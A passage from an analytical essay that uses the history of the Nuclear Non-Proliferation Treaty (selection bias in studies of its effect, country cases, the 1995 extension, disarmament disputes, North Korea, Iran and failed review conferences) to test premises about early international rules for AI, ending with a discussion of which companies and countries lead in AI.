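Comparing members with non-members could make the treaty look extremely effective even if it did nothing, because countries that don't want the bomb may be more likely to join. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want the bomb and that the treaty has no effect on anyone. If 88 of the 90 uninterested countries join, and so do 4 of the 10 interested ones, then 4 of the 92 members will pursue the bomb, or about 4 per cent, compared with 6 of the 8 outsiders, or 75 per cent. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued along these lines that the treaty is an effect of nonproliferation and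 not a cause.

Selection can also make the treaty's effect look smaller than it was. Washington pressed hardest for signatures from the countries it worried about, such as West Germany and South Korea. If such countries joined reluctantly and membership then made a weapons programme too risky, the treaty restrained them, even though their presence makes members as a group look more interested in the bomb. A treaty can also bind a government that did not choose it, because a new leader who wants the bomb may inherit a predecessor's ratification and be unable to expel the inspectors without alerting rivals.

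CSIS's companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that the data do not show which governments wanted weapons. Those that did had every reason to look like those that did not. The article uses the term "fundamentally unidentified", from the econometricians Josh Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, for questions that data of this kind may never answer.

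Researchers have had the same argument about other treaties. In 2005 Jana von Stein claimed that an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments mostly screened for countries that would have complied anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias was a problem but replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Likewise, proof that most NPT members never wanted the bomb would not show that the treaty failed to restrain the others.

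### What the statistical studies found

Of thirteen earlier studies of the association between the treaty and proliferation, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies generally treated each country in each year as one observation and tested which features (rivals, wealth, industry, treaty membership) were associated with a weapons programme. Jo and Gartzke's 2007 study found that signatories were less likely to start a programme, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation across the international system.

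These results rest on so few cases that one or two decisions about which countries had a programme can change a finding. Jo and Gartzke, for example, leave out Australia, because they regard its work in the 1950s as part of the British project, and Egypt, because its ambitions never became an actual programme.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) tries to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT from its observable characteristics, paired countries inside the treaty in a given year with similar ones outside it, and compared how often each group pursued or acquired weapons. Matching should remove the members that make the treaty look effective only because they had no interest in weapons, since they have no counterparts outside it.

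For similar countries, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If these estimates are right, membership cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

The result depends on the assumption that the traits Fuhrmann and Lupu measured capture how much a government wanted the bomb, and they acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. If two countries look alike on these traits but one secretly wants a weapon and stays out of the treaty for that reason, matching will attribute to the treaty a difference that already existed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their finding. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

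Matching also assumes that the treaty left outsiders unaffected. This is doubtful, because exporters applied their rules to everyone, including Brazil and Argentina, which were trying to build nuclear industries while outside the treaty. If the treaty restrained outsiders as well, comparing them with members understates its effect. The comparison also has to rely mainly on the 1970s and 1980s, since very few countries have stayed outside the treaty since then.

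Fuhrmann and Lupu provide the best statistical evidence for premise 4, and it should raise confidence that the treaty restrained some states. It can't show which states or how, so the individual cases matter.

### Allies protected and threatened

A state under another's nuclear protection has less need for its own bomb. Robichaud stresses that the protected state had to give up its nuclear ambitions in return. But protection cannot fully explain the restraint, because Britain and France built bombs while allied with the United States.

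West Germany is the most studied case. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, as part of the agreement that brought the country into NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and a few years later his government discussed joint production with France and Italy until de Gaulle ended the talks. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that a security guarantee may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave. American officials made such threats in the early 1960s, when Adenauer was moving closer to de Gaulle. Jonas Schneider responded to Gerzhoy's account in their exchange *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (2016), and historians have not settled how much the threats achieved.

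Domestic politics also influenced West Germany's decision to sign. The governing coalition of the late 1960s was divided over the treaty, and the country signed in November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt formed a government without the Christian Democrats.

South Korea began working towards a nuclear weapon in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there. President Park Chung-hee's government ratified the NPT in April 1975 while still negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. Buying the plant was legal because it would have been under inspection. American officials then warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger a loan for a power reactor and the whole security relationship, and the government gave up the plant early in 1976.

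Taiwan is an even harder case for the view that the pledge itself was decisive. It ratified the treaty in 1970 but kept working towards a weapon. Under American pressure it closed its reprocessing laboratory in the 1970s, but the work resumed. In 1988 a senior scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

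American pressure, rather than treaty membership, ended the programme in both countries. Korda (2018) concludes from the history of such alliances that assurance alone or threats alone will probably encourage an ally to hedge by keeping the option of a weapon open. That fits South Korea, where troop withdrawals had weakened the assurance before Washington made any threats.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, is more sceptical about coercion. He argues that American threats mattered less than many analysts assume, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States does more to end a nuclear weapons programme. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, both relied on American nuclear technology for their electricity. He also argues that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a programme than to stop one already under way.

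### Threats that work before anyone sees them

The United States passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing equipment without adequate safeguards. Sanctions appear to have a poor record, since they did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

Miller argued in a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, that this record is misleading. A government that depends on American trade or aid, and believes it will lose them if it starts a nuclear weapons programme, does not start one. Washington therefore imposes sanctions mostly on governments that have little to lose or have already decided to accept the loss, and a list of sanctioned countries leaves out the governments that the threat deterred.

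Pakistan illustrates both the argument and its limits. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started the programme, said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment plant. Bhutto's successors expected that the penalty might not last, and the United States restored aid within three years because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

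Miller's theory is hard to test because its evidence consists mainly of programmes that never started. Countries dependent on the United States largely stopped launching them after the late 1970s, but over the same years exporters tightened their rules and most of these countries joined the treaty. Sanctions probably deserve some of the credit, but nobody can tell how much from the timing alone.

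### Sweden, and the respectability of going without

Sweden belonged to no alliance, so neither a formal guarantee nor a threat to end one can explain its choice not to build the bomb. Its defence researchers began studying the bomb soon after the Second World War, and in 1954 the commander-in-chief publicly asked for one. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation was among the strongest opponents. The government postponed the decision and kept up research that would preserve its "freedom of action".

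According to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968*, Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years by 1968. It attributes Sweden's decision to give them up to growing public opposition, American discouragement, a conflict between civil nuclear power and keeping the weapons option, and stronger international norms. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, likewise concludes that politics rather than a lack of technology ended the programme. He regards the final decision, which he dates to 1972, as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban.

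The conflict between weapons and civil nuclear power also arose outside Sweden. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. It argues that these programmes create political obstacles to a bomb. Electricity companies that buy foreign reactors and fuel have a lot to lose if their government is caught cheating. The treaty helps these companies argue against a bomb, because ratification ties their supplies to the government's compliance.

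The Swedish case also shows how a norm might add to restraint. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) notes that Sweden went from planning for nuclear weapons to leading the disarmament movement in the 1960s. Bergenäs, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes later governments of all parties as outspoken supporters of nonproliferation. The norm did not decide the Swedish debate, but it helped opponents of the bomb make their case. In 1968 a politician could present giving up the bomb as leadership, whereas ten years earlier it would have looked more like accepting a lower status.

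States outside the treaty also adjusted to the norm. India called its first test a peaceful explosion, and Israel has never officially confirmed that it has weapons. Both governments also had other motives, since an open declaration would have put foreign supplies or American support at risk. Still, neither wanted to present itself openly as a nuclear-armed state, the way France proudly had in 1960.

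### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal it built itself. It made six bombs despite foreign pressure, while its government was isolated over apartheid and worried about Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa. In 1989 the new president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered them destroyed. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, and many observers suspect his government did not want to leave the weapons to its successor.

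None of these reasons depended on the treaty. But South Africa wanted to end its isolation, and joining the NPT in 1991 was a recognized way to do it. IAEA inspectors then checked the country's accounts of its nuclear material, so other governments did not have to rely on its word alone. The case suggests that a country's security and politics change first, and that the treaty makes the change visible and harder to reverse.

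Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) does not count any of them as having possessed nuclear weapons, because they never had operational control. Ukraine could perhaps have gained control eventually, but at great expense and against the wishes of the United States and Russia. It agreed instead to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, aid and written assurances about its borders, and it joined the treaty in December 1994. Russia broke those assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022.

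The United States and Russia would have wanted the warheads moved even without a treaty. But the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state excluded new ones, so Ukraine could not join while keeping the weapons. The governments could therefore negotiate what Ukraine would get for giving them up without also having to negotiate whether it could be recognized as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty helped the negotiations in this way, but that is a smaller contribution than persuading Ukraine to disarm.

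The order of events in these six cases is worth setting out.

| Country | Gave up its weapons or the attempt | Joined the treaty | Other main pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1968–72 | 1970 | Party politics, civil nuclear industry |
| West Germany | Late 1960s | 1975 | American guarantee and threats |
| South Korea | 1976, for the French plant | 1975 | American loan and troops |
| Taiwan | 1988 | 1970 | American pressure after a defection |
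| South Africa | 1989–91 | 1991 | End of the Cold War and of white rule |
| Ukraine | 1994–96 | 1994 | Lack of control, aid, assurances |

No government abandoned its weapons simply because it had joined the treaty. Ratification clearly came before abandonment only in South Korea and Taiwan, and both also needed American pressure. The treaty was usually part of a settlement that other pressures had brought about.

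### What the treaty added to the other causes

The treaty mattered most by making the other pressures easier to apply. Before the treaty, for example, American officials had considered helping some allies get the bomb while discouraging others, and each ally could hope to be the exception. After 1968, Washington could refuse South Korea by citing a rule that also covered West Germany and Japan. The rule bound the suppliers too, so an ally could not expect a friendlier administration to hand over warheads.

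Robichaud thinks that joining the NPT and a regional nuclear-free zone also let countries show their neighbours that they were not seeking weapons, and so could help them avoid arms races that none of them wanted. The Middle East still faces the risk of such a race. RANE's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 50* (2018) reports the Saudi crown prince's warning that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. When a country's restraint depends on its neighbour's, reliable information about that neighbour is valuable. Countries can also get this information outside the treaty. Argentina and Brazil set up their own joint inspection agency in 1991, several years before either of them joined the NPT.

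Finally, the treaty gives other governments grounds to penalize a country that breaks it. CSIS accepts that the NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but argues that it helps countries see when and where to use sanctions or force. After Iran's secret nuclear plants were exposed, the IAEA described them in detail, its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. India and Pakistan had broken no such promise when they tested weapons in 1998, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on them within about three years.

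The article is less convincing where it counts Israel's air strikes as enforcement of the treaty, which Israel has not joined. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the IAEA considered Iraq to be in compliance, and the agency largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Both attacks relied on Israeli intelligence and would have been possible without the treaty.

The treaty's contribution also depended on a state willing to act on it, usually the United States. *Durable institution under fire?* notes that the regime had its successes when the world had one or two superpowers, and asks whether it can last with more great powers competing.

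Premise 4 is therefore probably true, but only of a fairly small group of states. Most members never wanted the bomb, and a few governments wanted it too much for any treaty to stop them. Perhaps a dozen countries fell in between, with the means, some motive, and leaders who were undecided or exposed to pressure. The treaty made it easier to demand restraint from these countries and less humiliating for them to accept it. That the treaty alone restrained any of them would be hard to show from the cases.

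### Whether the false forecasts count against early rules

If few states were ever going to build the bomb, the negotiators of the 1960s acted on a mistaken fear. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of history that shaped their expectations and limited the policies they could imagine. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that experts still often warn that one new nuclear state will set off a runaway process, and the Quincy Institute worries today that long-time non-nuclear states could start regional cascades of proliferation.

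Not everyone in the 1960s and 1970s was so pessimistic. George Quester's 1973 book, which surveyed the countries reluctant to sign the treaty, was cautiously optimistic, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). The blog adds that dire predictions have been least accurate for countries that depended on the United States for their security.

Defenders of early rules can reply that the forecasts described what would happen if nobody acted, and that governments then acted. This is partly right, since Washington did change its policy after the Gilpatric report. But it doesn't explain why all of the forecasts were wrong. Analysts chose countries by counting reactors and engineers, and many of the countries they listed had little interest in the bomb at the time.

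That mistake offers some support for early norms. Many governments able to build nuclear weapons were undecided, and an undecided government is easier to persuade before it has built the laboratories and made promises to its generals. Sweden postponed its decision for years, which gave opponents of the bomb time to win. If capable governments had built weapons as reliably as Healey believed, a norm would have been useless, and only denying them the technology could have worked.

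But the same mistake weakens the most common way of measuring what the treaty achieved, which is to compare the nine nuclear states that exist today with the figure of as many as 25 that Kennedy mentioned. Many of the governments that make up the difference would have gone without the bomb anyway. The forecast was therefore too high, and an advocate of early AI norms who relies on this comparison overstates the treaty's effect.

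## Permanent inequality and the disputes it has caused

Premise 5 is that the rule outlasts the advantage of the states that wrote it. By the simplest measure, the premise holds for the NPT, since the ability to make a bomb has spread far beyond the original five and only one member has ever announced that it was leaving. But the negotiators made the treaty very hard to change, which preserved a ranking of states that many governments now resent. A rule can be durable without being legitimate, in the sense that the states it binds think it fair.

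### The clauses that fixed the order

The cutoff date in Article IX, 1 January 1967, had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing later. India could join only by giving up its weapons.

Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, makes the cutoff date almost impossible to move, and the parties have never amended the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's 35-member board. The same states must then ratify it, and it binds only parties that have ratified it. Any one of the five can therefore block a new date or a deadline for disarmament. The rule also protects some weaker states, since Brazil or South Africa, when on the board, could stop the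 nuclear powers from narrowing the right to civil nuclear energy.

The first part of Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must describe those events to the other parties and to the Security Council, but the treaty gives neither the power to refuse the withdrawal.

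The second part dealt with how long the treaty would last. The superpowers' draft of August 1967 had no end date. Italy, West Germany and other allies did not want to bind all their future governments to a rule whose effects nobody could foresee, and the superpowers settled on 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This was the only decision the treaty gave the states without nuclear weapons in which the nuclear powers had no veto.

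### How 25 years became permanent

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted the treaty to become permanent, and Canada collected signatures for that option. By the third week it had at least 90, more than half the membership, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group whose observers followed the talks. The parties could not agree on how to vote, particularly on whether the ballot should be secret. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, instead asked them to agree only that a majority favoured permanence. On 11 May they decided without a vote that, because such a majority existed, the treaty would continue indefinitely. According to Rauf and Johnson's *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, 174 of the 178 members took part.

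The decision was part of a package, which diplomats called "permanence with accountability", as PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, recalls. The other parts were what the nuclear powers offered in return:

- a strengthened review process, with preparatory meetings in most of the years between conferences;
- a set of principles and objectives, which South Africa had suggested, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and an early end to talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons;
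- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored.

Shortly before the conference, the five nuclear-weapon states had also promised, with some exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none.

The parties never agreed on how these promises related to the extension. Many argued that the permanent extension was conditional on the first two decisions, because the conference had adopted those first. The nuclear powers and their allies treated each decision as separate. The Acronym Institute thought the agreement depended in part on ambiguities that each government could interpret to suit its audience at home.

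Critics object that the weaker states gave away their only leverage in exchange for promises. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), non-aligned governments had wanted the test ban finished by April 1995 because they feared that pressure on the nuclear powers would fade after the conference. China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the conference ended, and France announced a month later that it would resume testing.

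Negotiators met the one promise that had a deadline by finishing the test ban treaty in 1996, and France and China stopped testing that year. The treaty has never entered into force, because eight of the states that must ratify it have not done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Talks on fissile material have been stalled for decades. This record fits the critics' argument fairly well, although people inside several nuclear-armed governments supported a test ban for other reasons.

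It is less clear that the weaker states could have done much better. Refusing to extend the treaty would have released their neighbours as well as themselves, so their threat to refuse was never very credible. Extending it for another 25 years was a more realistic option, and would have brought the question back in 2020. But Canada had majority support for making the treaty permanent, and some of the signatories, such as Ireland, wanted this despite being unhappy with progress on disarmament.

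### The duty to disarm

Non-nuclear states expected the inequality to be temporary. They understood disarmament to mean that the five nuclear powers would eventually negotiate their arsenals away, "so that ultimately all States would receive equal treatment", according to a note by the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law (2009). The drafters of Article VI had weakened the duty to negotiate, but the International Court of Justice partly restored it in 1996, advising that states must both pursue negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament and conclude them. The opinion was not binding. When the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued Britain, India and Pakistan over disarmament, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without ruling on the merits.

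The high point of the review process came in 2000, when the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They also agreed on steps that included bringing the test ban treaty into force early and preserving the 1972 American-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left the missile-defence treaty two years later and has never ratified the test ban.

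The number of nuclear weapons fell a long way after the Cold War, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side's deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other. Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. According to Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce their arsenals, and none of the five that the NPT recognizes can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, but the absence of negotiations is not in dispute.

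The nuclear powers have replied in different ways. The United States points out that all five have duties under Article VI and that it has proposed talks among them. China answers that the countries with the largest arsenals must disarm first, and that it has "no interest" in the American proposal. Russia has offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Britain and France call proliferation the main threat to the treaty, and the United States told the 2026 review conference that it was a non-proliferation treaty, not a disarmament treaty.

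Some of this is fair. Arms control is simpler between two superpowers than among three, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted now that China is building up. But Article VI requires negotiation even when relations are poor. All five nuclear-weapon states are modernizing their weapons, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. In the 1990s the nuclear powers could answer that they were negotiating and reducing their arsenals, but they can no longer say so.

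### Better terms for outsiders

The 1995 conference endorsed a principle, adopted by nuclear exporters in 1992, that non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities before they can buy reactors or fuel. This gave treaty members an advantage over India and Pakistan. After the United States proposed nuclear trade with India in 2005, many suppliers ignored the principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formally exempted India from it in September 2008.

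India agreed to open its civil reactors to inspection and to continue its moratorium on tests, but kept its weapons and military plants. Supporters of the exemption argued that India would never disarm, that it had not spread the technology to others, and that inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. Opponents answered that imported uranium for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. The damage to the treaty's bargain is clearer than the effect on India's arsenal, because members had given up nuclear weapons partly for access to civil technology, and a country that had refused to do so now had the same access. Pakistan has asked for the same exemption.

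Arab governments have a similar complaint about Israel. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) argues that the 1995 Middle East resolution was essential to getting them to accept the treaty's permanent extension. Rauf, a former IAEA official who was on Canada's delegation that year, is a severe critic of the nuclear powers. The resolution called on every state in the region to join the NPT and accept inspection of its nuclear facilities. Israel is the only one that has not joined, and Rauf puts its arsenal at 80 to 90 warheads. The 2010 review conference called for a regional meeting in 2012, which never took place. The United Nations has held sessions on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region since 2019, but Israel does not attend.

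The United States holds that the states of the Middle East must themselves agree on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction and that outsiders cannot impose one. This is a reasonable description of how treaties work, but it also means that the sponsors' 1995 promise, for which Arab states gave up a vote, depended on a government that had never joined the treaty.

### The treaty that bans the weapons outright

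Governments frustrated with Article VI wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted for at the United Nations in July 2017. The treaty took effect in January 2021. It bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and applies equally to states that tested them before 1967 and those that did not.

By December 2026 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. France has been the treaty's harshest critic, arguing that it undermines deterrence and endangers Europe. The parties insist that it complements the NPT.

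So far, none of the states that joined the new treaty has left the NPT or reduced its cooperation with inspectors. The new treaty cannot disarm states that do not join it. It matters for premise 5 because states unhappy with an unequal rule added a stricter one and went on obeying the first. A government that wanted the bomb would have gained nothing by signing the new treaty.

### North Korea's exit

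North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

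The other parties have never decided whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Some argue that it had to give a new three months' notice, or that it could not escape responsibility for its existing breaches by leaving. Presidents of review conferences have left the question open to avoid a dispute at the start. The Security Council receives notice of a withdrawal so that it can respond, but it did not act on this one and imposed sanctions only after North Korea had tested missiles and a bomb.

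This was close to what the State Department analyst had warned of in 1968, that a country could prepare inside the treaty and then leave. Several governments have since proposed requiring a departing state to return the equipment it imported as a member or keep it under inspection, but the parties have not adopted this as a general rule. Other members did not follow North Korea out. Japan and South Korea, which had the most to fear from its weapons and the industry to build their own, stayed in under American protection.

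### Attacks on inspected plants

Iran has been a party to the treaty since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. Both countries began attacking Iran again in February 2026. Before the first strikes, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That is about ten of the agency's "significant quantities".

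The NPT does not prohibit members from attacking each other's nuclear plants, but the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence for their strikes on Iran, which the Council had not authorized. But Iran had no nuclear weapon, and a finding that a country has breached its safeguards agreement gives nobody a right to bomb it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the Charter's principles, international law and the agency's statute, according to his November report, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

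In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor. The Council has passed no such resolution about the strikes on Iran, in which a permanent member took part. Rauf notes that only non-Western delegations condemned those strikes at the 2026 review conference.

The attacks destroyed buildings and left inspectors not knowing where the uranium was. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 but has since let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station. On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November the agency reported that it lacked the information to conclude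 that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. This does not show that Iran is building a bomb. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended.

In September, 130 Iranian members of parliament called for withdrawal under Article X, complaining of "structural discrimination" and arguing that inspections had helped Iran's enemies choose their targets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, also asked the authorities to discuss leaving. The foreign ministry answered later that month that no such decision had reached it and that Iran was still bound by the treaty (Fakti.bg, *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Russia and China do not support a withdrawal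 (Мельникова, 2026, *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, Izvestia).

Other governments could draw two opposite lessons from North Korea and Iran. North Korea left the treaty, built the bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and lost its enrichment plants to attack, which suggests that leaving is safer. However, Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power station needed, so a government might as easily conclude that the danger lies in getting close to a weapon without building one. Which lesson governments draw will depend partly on whether a country that opens everything to inspectors can expect to be left alone.

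### Three conferences without a document

Review conference rules allow votes, but by custom the parties adopt a final document only by consensus, so any party can block it.

| Year | Agreed final document? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament and the test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | |
| 1990 | No | The test ban |
| 1995 | No, but agreed the extension package | Disarmament |
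| 2000 | Yes | |
| 2005 | No | The 2000 commitments, Iran, the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | |
| 2015 | No | A conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

The treaty survived four conferences without an agreed review before 2015, but the recent run of three consecutive failures is the first. The United States blocked the document in 2015 and Russia did so in 2022, both over passages about regional disputes that no review conference could have settled.

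The 2026 NPT review conference (27 April to 22 May) broke down over paragraph 15 of the draft, which stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited by Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the American delegation insisted on the line. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. Iran already has this duty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, although "never" goes beyond the treaty, which any member may leave, so the dispute was about whose breach the document would name.

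The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that the draft lacked consensus and did not put it forward, so no country had to formally block it. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he told the delegates, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The American representative suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, responded to such doubts by saying that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force.

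The draft would have given non-nuclear states little even if the conference had adopted it. Successive versions dropped the statement that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, along with criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. The final version asked the nuclear powers for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that it did not ask them to negotiate on disarmament, which Article VI already requires. The five nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, yet they worked together to remove specific commitments. The next conference is in 2031.

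### Whether a rule can last when its members think it unfair

Few of the governments that complain most about unfairness are ones that might build a bomb. After the conference, Ireland criticized the nuclear powers on behalf of a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Several of these countries gave up nuclear weapons or programmes, and Mexico led the effort to keep them out of Latin America. They object that others still have the bomb, and building their own would not change that. Governments that consider leaving the treaty usually cite a particular enemy. Iran now makes both complaints, but its parliament began to press seriously for withdrawal after the bombing, when the inequality was more than fifty years old.

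Members also have reasons to stay in a treaty they dislike. Each benefits from its neighbours' restraint, and leaving would alarm those neighbours and endanger supplies of reactor fuel. Even Iran gains something from membership, which strengthens its right to enrich uranium and its case against the attacks.

The ban itself can probably survive much resentment, but the parts of the system that need willing cooperation are more vulnerable. Brazil announced in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and still has not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Egypt has also refused the protocol, citing Israel. Inspectors therefore have weaker powers in both countries than they would if the bargain had more support. Robichaud hopes early rules will harden, but under the NPT this depended on governments agreeing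 to each new step, and resentment makes such agreement harder to get.

Enforcement has suffered too. The UN Security Council sanctioned Iran after the 2006 referral because Russia and China voted with the West. In 2026 they called the referral politicized. Their rivalry with the United States probably explains this more than concern for fairness does, but the attacks on inspected plants gave them a legal argument that many other governments accept.

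On this record, premise 5 is true of the ban on new nuclear weapons but false of the bargain that was meant to make the ban acceptable. The ban has lasted partly because its terms are nearly impossible to amend and partly because most members would want it anyway. By making the NPT permanent in 1995, the weaker states gave up a chance to reopen its terms. If they had extended it by 25 years instead, a majority would probably have renewed it in 2020, since few governments want a world without it. But they could first have asked Washington and Moscow what would replace their last arms treaty, which then had months to run. The same choice between permanence and a chance to renegotiate arises over sunset clauses in proposed AI agreements.

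## Who leads in AI and whether they could agree

Premise 6 is that a few actors lead in AI in late 2026 and that they could agree on a rule. The number of leaders depends on whether one counts companies or countries, and on how far behind an actor can be and still count as a leader.

### Five companies or two countries

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a safety accord at the White House, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Nvidia mainly sells chips, while the other five, also American, compete to build the best general-purpose models. The list of signatories shows which companies the US government thought it had to deal with, though it doesn't rank them.

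It includes no foreign developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies train large models, as does Mistral in France. Roughly a dozen companies are either leaders or some months behind them.

If we count countries, two lead in AI. Trump told reporters in November that the United States was first, China was second and nobody else was close (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He had reason to boast, but the order is not seriously disputed. By this count, AI has fewer leaders than nuclear weapons had when the superpowers drafted the NPT, because five states had tested a bomb by then.

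### How long a lead lasts

The first five nuclear powers arrived slowly.

| State | First test | Time since the previous state's first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | 7 years 4 months |
| China | October 1964 | 4 years 8 months |

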